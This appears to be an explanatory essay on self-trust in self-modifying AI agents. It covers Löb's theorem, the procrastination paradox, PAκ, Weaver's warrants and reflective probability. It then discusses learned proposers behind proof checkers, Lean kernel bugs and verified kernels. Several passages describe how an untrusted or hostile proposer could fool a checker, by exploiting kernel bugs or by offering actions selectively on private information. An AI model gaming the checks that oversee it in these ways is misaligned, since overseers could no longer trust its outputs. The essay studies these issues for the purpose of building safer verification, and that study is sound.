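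All the agents have proved something false. Their theories imply that the line reaches an agent that cannot rely on its successor's proof and so must press the button itself. In effect, the agents are putting off pressing the button until someone finds a contradiction in set theory.

The paradox may matter less in practice, since no real machine has infinitely many successors. A deadline removes it, because the last agent before the deadline has no successor to rely on and so presses the button. Discounting the future also helps. If a late press is worth almost nothing, the agents have a reason not to wait. But discounting does not suit every goal. It implies that a civilisation that flourishes for long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

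The paradox is perhaps most useful as a test of soundness. If a theory is sound and proves that someone will press the button, then someone will, so a line of agents can procrastinate forever only if their theories prove falsehoods.

### A sound descent for goals of the form "never"

A small change makes every theory in the sequence sound. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Christiano in which each theory proves only the next one's consistency. Tₙ is now PA plus the single axiom ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The consistency proof is nearly the same as before, and the theories are sound because the one axiom each adds to PA is true.

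For some goals, the parent only needs Tₙ₊₁ to be consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "if the successor does b, the world is never destroyed", but the successor does b and the world is destroyed a century later. If a computer can in principle work out the state of the world at any given time, PA can verify by calculation that the destruction happens. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it proves this too, which makes it inconsistent. The parent has an axiom that rules out this inconsistency, so it can trust Tₙ₊₁'s proofs that something never happens.

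The same reasoning fails for claims that something will happen eventually. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, and it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed. The search will go on forever, but no finite calculation reveals the mistake.

Later agents in this line lose theorems, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this. But the theories' strength, as measured by their proof-theoretic ordinals, cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on they all have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as PA from the start, but had not had time to check.

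The method is harder to extend to a goal such as "reach a safe state and stay in it forever". This goal has the form "for some n, every m passes this test", and no program can list an infinite sequence of theories in which each is right about all statements of this form and proves that the next one is too. An agent with one fixed goal needs less trust than that, so the result does not rule out every design. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* constructs such sequences by allowing definitions that no program can evaluate. Each theory then proves the next one right only under a description that a machine cannot check against the successor's actual axioms, which seems of little use to an agent that has to build the successor.

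### One theory and an unknown number

Fallenstein's attempt from 2012, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up in their paper, lets the parent and successor use exactly the same theory. Call it PAκ. It is PA with one new symbol, κ, which names some whole number, though no axiom gives its value. For every formula φ, PAκ has the axiom

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1),

where □ stands for provability in PAκ itself. If PAκ proves something about κ, an agent may conclude that it holds for the number one below κ, provided that there is such a number.

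Someone reasoning outside PAκ can show by induction that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, every axiom holds because its condition κ > 0 fails. Suppose the axioms are all true when κ is 7. Then everything PAκ proves is also true when κ is 7, so if PAκ proves φ(κ), then φ(7) is true. This is what the axiom for φ requires when κ is 8, so the axioms are also true when κ is 8. The same step works from every number to the next.

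Löb's theorem still prevents PAκ from proving even that κ is greater than 0. If PAκ could prove this, then for any sentence φ that does not mention κ, the axiom would reduce to the ordinary soundness schema, □φ → φ, and PAκ would be inconsistent.

To use this theory, an agent has to state its goal in terms of κ. Suppose that each agent takes an action only if PAκ proves that the action leads to no disaster during the next κ steps. (An agent that finds no such action shuts down harmlessly.) A parent considers building a successor, which will act one step later. It can reason as follows:

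1. The successor will act only if PAκ proves that its action leads to no disaster for κ steps after it takes over.
2. If κ > 0, the axiom applies, so there is no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over.
3. Building the successor takes one step and is harmless, so there is no disaster for κ steps from now.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, since no disaster can happen in zero steps.
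5. Either way, there is no disaster for κ steps from now.

Line 5 is exactly what the parent must prove before it acts. The successor can use the same argument to build its own successor, and the number of steps covered doesn't shrink with each generation, because the κ steps are always counted from the present. In the example with the two registers, the parent can now prove that no successor will lose $1,000 by writing a wrong pair for κ steps.

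Since PAκ is sound for every value of κ, an outsider can conclude from a proof of safety for κ steps that there will be no disaster for a million steps, or for any other number. The agent itself cannot conclude this because, as far as it can prove, κ might be 0, in which case its guarantee covers no time at all.

The unknown number also prevents procrastination. An agent that wants to leave the button to its successor can prove only that if κ > 0, someone will press it later. It cannot prove that κ > 0, so it cannot use this argument to justify waiting.

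*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems in this area, says that the κ construction and Fallenstein's sound descent both avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It adds that people's dissatisfaction with them "seems insufficiently articulated", and mentions self-trust as one concern. If an agent's records show that it proved φ(κ) last year and then deleted the proof, the agent can now conclude only that, if κ > 0, φ(κ − 1) holds. It has to trust its past work slightly less than its present work, although it used the same theory both times. Goals can also be hard to express. "No disaster for κ steps" is a natural way to describe safety, but it is much less clear how to express "find the best cancer treatment" so that it survives losing one step at each handover.

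### Weaver's notion of a warrant

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with a simpler rule, under which a machine that reasons in a theory S may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. If its assistant reports that S proves A (□A), the machine cannot act on the report, because it cannot infer A from □A. It has to obtain the proof and check every line. If the machine itself discovers that a proof of A exists but is astronomically long, it can never act.

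Letting □A ("A is provable") permit whatever A permits solves only part of the problem. The machine could then act after proving either A or □A, but it might be able to prove only "A or □A" and neither statement separately, even though either would permit the action. The rule can also fail when permission depends on a general statement, "A(n) for every n". The machine may be able to prove that every instance is provable, yet be unable to prove the general statement.

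Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could avoid the last problem by being reflectively coherent, which means that whenever it proves "for every n, A(n) is provable", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind has this property. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves that A(n) is provable for every n, by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S were reflectively coherent, it would then prove that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is its own consistency. The first half of this argument also explains why Artemov's selector proofs are so easy to obtain.

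Weaver's alternative is to add a predicate for "there is a perfect rational justification for asserting this", which philosophers call warranted assertibility. Write W(A) for "A is warranted". The main rules are:

- If A, then W(A).
- W(A or B) is equivalent to "W(A) or W(B)", and W passes through "and" and "for every n" in the same way.
- If W(A → B), then W(A) → W(B).

No rule leads from W(A) back to A. The logic is also intuitionistic for sentences that contain W, so it does not assume that every such sentence is either true or false.

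These omissions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not warranted". If L holds, it is warranted by the first rule and unwarranted by its own definition, so L is false. If there were also a rule from W(L) to L, it would follow that L is not warranted, because L is false. But "L is not warranted" is equivalent to L, so L would also be true.

A new system extends S with W, these rules, and an axiom stating that the axioms are warranted. This system proves that everything it proves is warranted. The argument goes through any proof line by line, using the fact that the axioms are warranted and the rule of inference preserves warrant. The system also proves that its own consistency is warranted. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system proves □A → W(A) rather than □A → A.

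Weaver then lets the machine take any action given W(A) that it could take given A. The machine can now act on a report that A is provable. It can also act on "A or □A", which yields "W(A) or W(A)" and therefore W(A). If each A(n) is provable, each is warranted, and so is the statement that A(n) holds for every n.

The rules are compatible with every sentence being warranted, including false ones, so an agent inside the system cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unwarranted. If S is sound, this causes no trouble in arithmetic, because the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or that one is warranted. If S is consistent but unsound, the permission rule can fail badly. For example, when S is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is warranted. The agent's safety therefore depends on the soundness of S, which only someone outside the system can affirm.

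A successor that acts by itself needs a more elaborate construction. Weaver adds a separate unknown number for each agent, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with each number one greater than the next (κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1), without end. The first agent acts only if it can prove "it is warranted that it is warranted that … G", where G is the goal and "it is warranted that" appears κ₁ times. Its successor has to prove the same with κ₂ repetitions. The parent knows that whatever the successor proves is warranted, which adds one repetition to the successor's κ₂ and gives the κ₁ that the parent needs. So the parent may build the successor, and every later agent may build another.

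All the agents use the same theory, though each has a slightly different standard for action. No ordinary number can be κ₁, because κ₁ must stay above zero after any number of subtractions. The axioms are still consistent, since a proof can use only finitely many of them, and any finite set of them holds if κ₁ is large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number". He assumes that his theorems carry over to the extended theory, and thinks a more standard solution is unlikely unless someone changes the problem. Fallenstein's κ seems easier to accept, because every ordinary number is a possible value for it.

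### Giving up self-knowledge

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* also proposes two logics of knowledge and belief in which the proof of Löb's theorem fails. They omit positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, which is the counterpart of D3.

Two logics replace positive introspection with a weaker condition. In one, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs do not rule out that it knows φ. In the other, it believes φ only if its knowledge does not rule this out. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows φ would be stronger, but it would restore positive introspection, because knowledge implies belief in these logics. Agents in these logics can be unsure what they believe, but they can consistently believe that they do not believe contradictions.

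This may be a more realistic picture of human belief, but it does not help an agent that relies on proof. PA satisfies D3 because it can check by calculation that a proof exists. The logics also do not describe successors.

Both logics have a more serious problem in how they treat knowledge, because they keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D". The argument that ruled out Rosser's version of provability, with knowledge in place of proof, then leads to a contradiction, and it does not use positive introspection. The logics are consistent as long as they have no sentences like D, but they were designed for agents that can form such sentences.

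A machine can instead give up knowledge of its own code, which allows it to know that its knowledge is true. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a familiar result that an idealised truthful machine cannot know both its own truthfulness and its own code. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, provided that it does not know which code. This limitation is awkward for self-modification. The machine could write a program that happened to be an exact copy of itself, but it would not know that it had done so, and it could not infer anything about the copy from knowing that it was itself truthful.

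Agents can also use Löb's theorem. In one example, a line of agents all reason in PA, and each may continue or quit. Continuing is best as long as no later agent blows everything up. Each agent goes through a fixed list of claims about what its actions would achieve, and acts on the first one it can prove. The first claim on every list is that continuing leads to the best outcome. Let φ be "every agent continues". If φ is provable in PA, each agent can prove the first claim on its list, so it continues, and φ is true. PA can prove this conditional from the agents' code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and every agent continues.

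But this argument for trust fails if the first claim on the next agent's list is a claim in favor of blowing everything up, even if it is absurd. PA would prove the claim if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

### Whether the definition of trust is wrong

One critic accepts the mathematics but denies that it creates an obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T's soundness without having a proof of it. This reliance is part of how the agent applies its conclusions to the world, not a theorem. The agent should therefore be able to rely on T's soundness in the same way when another agent finds the same proofs. On this view, a definition of trust is bad if it leaves an agent unable to trust itself.

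This is a reasonable account of a theorem-proving assistant. In effect, it recommends the simple remedy Weaver considers, in which a report that A is provable permits whatever A permits. When a specific claim comes with a proof in T, the parent can rely on it without a general theorem about T.

However, the parent has to decide whether to build the successor before any such proofs exist. In the original problem, trusting a successor means letting it carry out important tasks based on reasoning the parent has not seen. If the parent's reliance on T plays no part in the decision to build, the parent is the same agent as before and the same proof applies to it. If it does, the parent is really using T⁺, and it can approve a successor that uses T but not one that uses T⁺.

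The critic answered that making sure a successor acts as promised is a separate problem. But in the 2013 model, the parent can check this by reading the successor's code, so that problem is not what stops it from delegating. The objection does not remove the obstacle, because it gives no rule for the parent to follow when deciding to delegate.

A better version of the objection is that an agent should use formal logic as a tool rather than base all its decisions on it. A learned system could decide when to rely on a proof, much as people do mathematics without first proving that their axioms are sound. That would avoid the 2013 result, but the system would then need some other reason to trust its successor.

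## A learned proposer behind a proof checker

A learned system can act on proofs without being trustworthy itself, provided a simpler program controls what it does. In section 5.2 of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide the successor into a proposer and a checker. The proposer suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action achieves the goal. The checker, which can be a short program, goes through the proof line by line, and the successor acts only if every line is correct. The proposer can be a neural network, a random search or anything else.

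The parent's original argument relied on the successor acting only on a proof. When a checker controls every action, this depends on the checker alone. If the proposer is incompetent, the checker rejects whatever it offers and the result is the harmless default, and even a hostile proposer has to produce a valid proof. So the parent can study the checker's code and ignore the proposer's. This helps because nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

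The proposer must have no way to act except through the checker. Even then, it keeps some influence because it chooses which provably acceptable actions to offer. If the goal is badly worded, it can offer an action that satisfies the wording but is useless.

Separating the proposer from the checker does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because a parent that reasons in T still cannot prove that whatever passes a checker for T is true. But the parent now has much less to trust: a theory, a small program and a statement of the goal.

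### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, its AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where this function equals zero lies on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language.

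The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They needed to know that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement, and that Lean's rules allowed every step, but not how reliable Claude is. Machines could check all three requirements once people had agreed on what the right statement was.

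The statement is short: every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also excludes s = 1, because the zeta function has no value there and Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Anyone who knows the subject can compare this with a textbook in a minute, although the definition of the zeta function takes longer to check. Mathlib contained the statement before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so Claude could not have chosen a more convenient one.

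Mistakes in a formal statement are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a mistake that makes a statement too weak can make a hard theorem easy to prove. Valid code can also prove something other than the intended theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

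Sometimes hardly anyone can vouch for a theorem's statement. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most difficult definitions, and considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is decent evidence, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But the proof was supposed to be trustworthy because people had checked the statement. Here an AI system helped to produce both the statement and the proof, so trust in the result depends partly on the proposer.

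### Bugs in the checker

Lean's proof checker is called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the kernel's error to a missing check on certain parts of type definitions. Lean's ordinary front end checks those parts, but the disproof bypassed it by sending a definition straight to the kernel.

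Some users suggested blocking this route. De Moura, who created Lean, thought this was the wrong fix: "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." Someone who wanted a false proof accepted could also edit the compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to catch the error by itself. This reasoning applies the 2013 argument to a real program.

The false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written second checker. It exploited both the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a prover's kernel, and thought that storing enormous proofs for such checkers was hardly worth it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI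 system specialised in security had helped to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. People found these flaws by searching for them, not by finding false theorems already in use, but the results suggest that a second checker is worth having.

A more capable proposer needs a more reliable checker, because a strong model could find in an afternoon a bug that an honest user might never stumble on. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, calls this worry theoretical because he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. But if a checker is safe only as long as the proposer isn't trying to fool it, the parent has to know something about the proposer after all.

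For the Riemann proof, the communities exported the proof as inert data, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since a proposer could otherwise add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland used Claude to run these checks, but published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat them.

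### A new checker needs approval too

Breitner first tried to get around the bugs with a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. This would have established little about the checker in general, but every proof it accepted would have come with its own guarantee. The extra work made the checker too slow. A parent that inspects each of its successor's proofs would be too slow for the same reason.

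Breitner then turned to a general proof. The result was con-leche, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude, the untrusted proposer in this case, wrote the new checker and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the old checker, Lean's official kernel, accepted the proof.

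The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so all of it can be true together. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean could not prove this without an assumption of this kind, because a checker that accepts everything Lean's logic allows is safe only if that logic is consistent.

The assumption is substantial. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that Lean's logic proves the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers as ZFC with an unlimited supply of strongly inaccessible cardinals, the very large infinite sizes mentioned earlier. Lean's logic can itself prove weaker systems consistent. For example, Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses it to prove that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent, assuming only that every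 statement is either true or false.

Consistency is enough to trust a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as it is for the "never" claims in Fallenstein's sound descent. If the hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation in Lean could prove that some nontrivial zero lies off the critical line, so Lean could not also prove the hypothesis without being inconsistent.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the software that turns that code into a running program. To guard against errors there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. This version, con-ron, also accepted the Riemann proof. The first attempt to check the Riemann proof with both programs had failed because the copies shipped with Lean did not support one kind of definition it uses. Sutherland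 found that a newer build of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Even a verified checker therefore needs successors, and its correctness proof must be revised for each one.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an older and more ambitious project by Mario Carneiro. It aims to verify a checker that closely follows the official kernel and to prove that Lean's logic is consistent. Carneiro's earlier consistency argument assumed ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. In August 2026 the computer-checked proof did not yet cover the part of Lean containing the bug used in the Collatz disproof, and the same bug had been copied from the kernel into Lean4Lean. De Moura thinks trying to finish the proof would have exposed it. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though Carneiro had not yet published it.

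### Provers that verify provers

Milawa, a theorem prover that predates language models, needs no assumption about its own consistency because it proves a weaker claim than that its theorems are true. Jared Davis built it in layers, and *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015) describes how its small kernel verifies that each extension is sound. The kernel, A, checks a proof that a more capable checker, B, accepts only formulas that A could prove itself. B can then check a similar proof about C, and so on. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because these proofs show only that if B accepts φ, then A has a proof of φ. To conclude φ itself, someone must already trust A. The chain can be any length without needing a stronger theory, but later checkers only find or check the same theorems more efficiently.

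In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's theorems are true. HOL4 is based on higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual objects. They proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. They then combined this with an earlier verification of a Lisp system down to the machine code, proving that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on that system. Anyone who relies on this result has to trust HOL4 and the description of the processor used in the proof.

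HOL needs an extra assumption to verify itself. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) uses HOL4 to define what HOL's formulas mean, prove its rules sound and verify a program that implements them. This formalisation is nicknamed Candle, according to *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Kumar had shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. HOL cannot prove that condition unless HOL is inconsistent.

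Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, replaced the condition with a simpler axiom, the existence of a large cardinal. Their tool then uses HOL4 to prove statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose φ is provable in HOL.
2. HOL's rules are sound, so φ is true in the model of HOL built from the large cardinal.
3. φ means the same inside that model as it does outside.
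4. So φ is true.

Most of the work is in line 3, because the model represents formulas and the things they describe as sets, and the tool must match these sets with the originals. If the proof of φ assumed n inaccessible cardinals, line 4 needs n + 1. This repeats the structure of the stacked theories of 2013, with cardinals in place of soundness schemas. With an infinite hierarchy of cardinals, Fallenstein and Kumar can also implement "model polymorphism", a relative of the κ construction.

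*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes one external and two internal reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's work. The external reviewer considered it an important milestone and knew of no earlier system that supported arbitrarily deep towers of such reasoning in a general-purpose prover. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not appear to have written a program inside HOL that could check proofs, and they had not tried their method on any self-updating software. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start on such a project immediately.

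The internal reviewers doubted that the problem was real. They expected AI systems to reason mainly by heuristics, and one thought a system could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. The other pointed out that a designer could get any finite number of successors by adding enough soundness axioms, and rated the work "less promising than usual" as safety research.

So far, the reviewers seem to be right about the reasoners, since Claude is a learned system that uses Lean as a tool. But people who wanted to rely on its proofs still needed a checker they could trust, and approving con-leche required an assumption about set theory that Lean cannot prove. Simply accepting that assumption was enough, because nobody needs con-leche to approve an endless line of successors by itself. People can look again whenever somebody proposes a new checker.

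### A coin that only the proposer has seen

All of this depends on the monotonicity of proof, which means that adding facts never makes a valid proof invalid. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, T plus any further fact proves it too. The checker can therefore ignore why the proposer offered a particular action, because no information the proposer left out could invalidate the proof.

A check on expected value, by contrast, can fail when the proposer has information the checker lacks, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show with a coin. Suppose the checker approves any action with an expected value of at least $20. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and the checker has no information about the result. An action that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails has an expected value of $30, so the checker approves it. (The 2013 paper mistakenly gives the average as $25, but either figure is above $20.)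 The proposer, however, has the result and offers this action only when the coin landed tails, so the action pays $10 every time the checker approves it.

The checker has made no mistake in its arithmetic. Its $30 is the average over all tosses, but it approves the action only on the tosses where the proposer offers it. Suppose the proposer always offers the action on tails, and on heads offers it with probability q. The average payoff when it makes an offer is then

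(50q + 10) / (q + 1),

which reaches $20 only if q is at least 1/3. Nothing in the description of the action reveals q. To find it, the checker needs to know what the proposer knows and how it chooses, which is just what the split was meant to make unnecessary. The proposer need not be malicious, either. Any habit of offering the action more often on tails lowers the average, and an acceptance test based on benchmark scores has a similar weakness.

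The checker could require a proof that the action pays at least $20 however the coin landed. That would block the bad offer and restore monotonicity, but almost no useful action in an uncertain world has such a guarantee. A parent that accepts some risk therefore has to treat the offer itself as evidence, which requires beliefs about what its successor believes.

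## Agents that hold probabilities about their own beliefs

An agent that acts on probabilities and wants to rely on a similar successor needs probabilities for statements about probabilities, including its own. Self-reference causes trouble here too. Suppose someone tells you, "You assign this statement a probability below 30%." If you give it 10%, you can see that it is true, so 10% is too low. If you give it 90%, it is false, so 90% is too high. Exactly 30% also seems wrong, because then the statement is false.

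### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a consistent answer. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences.

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence φ, and let Pr be a symbol in the system's language that stands for these probabilities. P describes the system from outside, as T ⊢ φ does, while Pr, like □, occurs in the sentences that the system has beliefs about. P must also be coherent, which means that a total weight of 1 can be spread over the structures that satisfy the system's axioms so that each P(φ) is the weight of the structures where φ holds. Every theorem then has probability 1, and every refutable sentence has probability 0.

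Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when the system is certain that Pr(φ) lies between a and b. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain that Pr(G) < 1, which makes it certain of G, so P(G) is 1 after all. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain that Pr(G) < 1, so P(G) should be below 1.

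The 2013 solution keeps only one direction. For every sentence φ, including sentences about Pr, and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

This is the reflection principle for probabilities. To see how it handles the 30% statement, let S be equivalent to "Pr(S) < 0.3".

- If P(S) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that Pr(S) < 0.3. That is S itself, so P(S) would be 1.
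- If P(S) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that Pr(S) > 0.3, which contradicts S, so P(S) would be 0.
- So P(S) is exactly 0.3.

The system is then certain that Pr(S) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any narrower range around 0.3, but it is uncertain which side of 0.3 Pr(S) is on. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the March 2013 post that announced the result, Yudkowsky describes this as about a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over. This is consistent because the chance that Pr(S) is under 0.3 is the probability of S.

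Under the weaker principle, the system makes small errors about its own probabilities. P(G) is 1, yet the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is less than 1, and also to the claims that Pr(G) is greater than 0.99, 0.999 and so on. So in the structures behind P, Pr(G) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. When a reader of the announcement objected to the one-way principle, a coauthor of the paper replied that programmers never rely on exact comparisons between rounded numbers either.

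### Existence without an algorithm

The proof that such a P exists starts with all the coherent ways to assign probabilities. Each assignment has a list of sentences that bound its probabilities as tightly as you like. If it gives φ probability 0.3, for example, the list includes "0.29 < Pr(φ) < 0.31". The proof pairs each assignment with all the assignments that are certain of every sentence on its list. An assignment satisfies the reflection principle if it is certain of every sentence on its own list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that at least one such assignment exists, but gives no way to find it.

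No program can compute P, so an agent that runs on a real machine cannot have these probabilities, and a better proof would not help. Suppose a program gave every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program gives D at most 1/2". If the program gives D more than 1/2, PA can verify this by calculation and refute D, so the value should have been below 1/2. If the program gives D at most 1/2, PA can verify that and prove D, so the value should have been above 1/2.

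Readers of the draft of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also found that it stated its main theorem only for sentences that don't mention Pr, which made the theorem trivial. The proof covered sentences that do mention Pr, and the authors corrected the statement.

A more serious objection was that the reflection principle allows an agent to make bad decisions. One reader imagined an agent that can take $5 or choose a gamble that pays $10 unless a particular sentence is true. The sentence is equivalent to "this sentence has probability below 10%", so its probability is exactly 10% and the gamble is worth $9 on average. But the principle allows the agent to be certain that it will take the $5 and to believe that, if it gambled, the sentence would probably be true. The gamble then looks worse than $5, so the agent turns it down and never finds out that it was wrong. Another reader had run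 into similar problems, because the principle hardly constrains an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it did something it is certain not to do.

The system also cannot endorse the reflection principle as a general truth about itself. Suppose it were certain of the instance "if Pr(G) < 1, then Pr gives probability 1 to 'Pr(G) < 1'". It is already certain that Pr(G) < 1, so it would conclude that Pr gives this claim probability 1. The claim is equivalent to G, so the system would also conclude that Pr(G) = 1 and therefore that G is false, which contradicts its certainty of G. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result. If P is coherent and satisfies the principle, it must give probability zero to the claim that Pr is coherent and satisfies the principle. That ended a plan to start with a small probability for this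 claim and build on it by repeated updating.

PA cannot prove its own consistency either, and a parent needs a general statement of this kind to approve a successor in advance. Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved. Resolving it would require a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem stops

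In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, checked whether Löb's theorem still applies to systems of this kind. Write □ₐQ for "Q has probability at least 1 − a", and read ⊢ as "the system proves". Each derivability condition now needs some margin for error:

- If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □ₐA for every a above 0.
- ⊢ □ₐ(A → B) → (□ₑA → □ₐ₊ₑB). The chances of error add up.
- ⊢ □ₐA → □ₛ□ₐ₊ₑA, for all s and e above 0. If A has probability at least 1 − a, the system can be almost certain of a slightly weaker claim about that probability.

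The last condition replaces D3. To see what the extra margin does, suppose the system proves "if Q has probability at least 89%, then Q". As in the original proof, take a sentence L, this time equivalent to "if L has probability at least 90%, then Q". The system can then reason as follows:

1. It is at least 99% likely that L implies "if L has probability at least 90%, then Q". This comes from the definition of L, with a margin of one percentage point.
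2. Suppose that L has probability at least 91%. Then "if L has probability at least 90%, then Q" has probability at least 90%, because the margins of 1 and 9 points add up to 10.
3. On the same supposition, it is at least 99% likely that L has probability at least 90%. This is the new version of D3, and it lowers the 91% to 90%.
4. So Q has probability at least 89%.
5. So Q is true, by the original assumption.

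The system has proved "if L has probability at least 91%, then Q". To finish the argument for Q, it would need to prove L itself, which is the same statement with 90% in place of 91%. Its proof doesn't cover probabilities between the two, such as 90.5%. A smaller margin narrows this gap but never closes it. If the new D3 had no margin, the gap would disappear and the system would prove Q.

A different proof might still have reached Q, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability close to zero. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held here, the system would also prove 0 = 1. Unlike PA, the system can prove that it does not believe this contradiction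 and still remain consistent.

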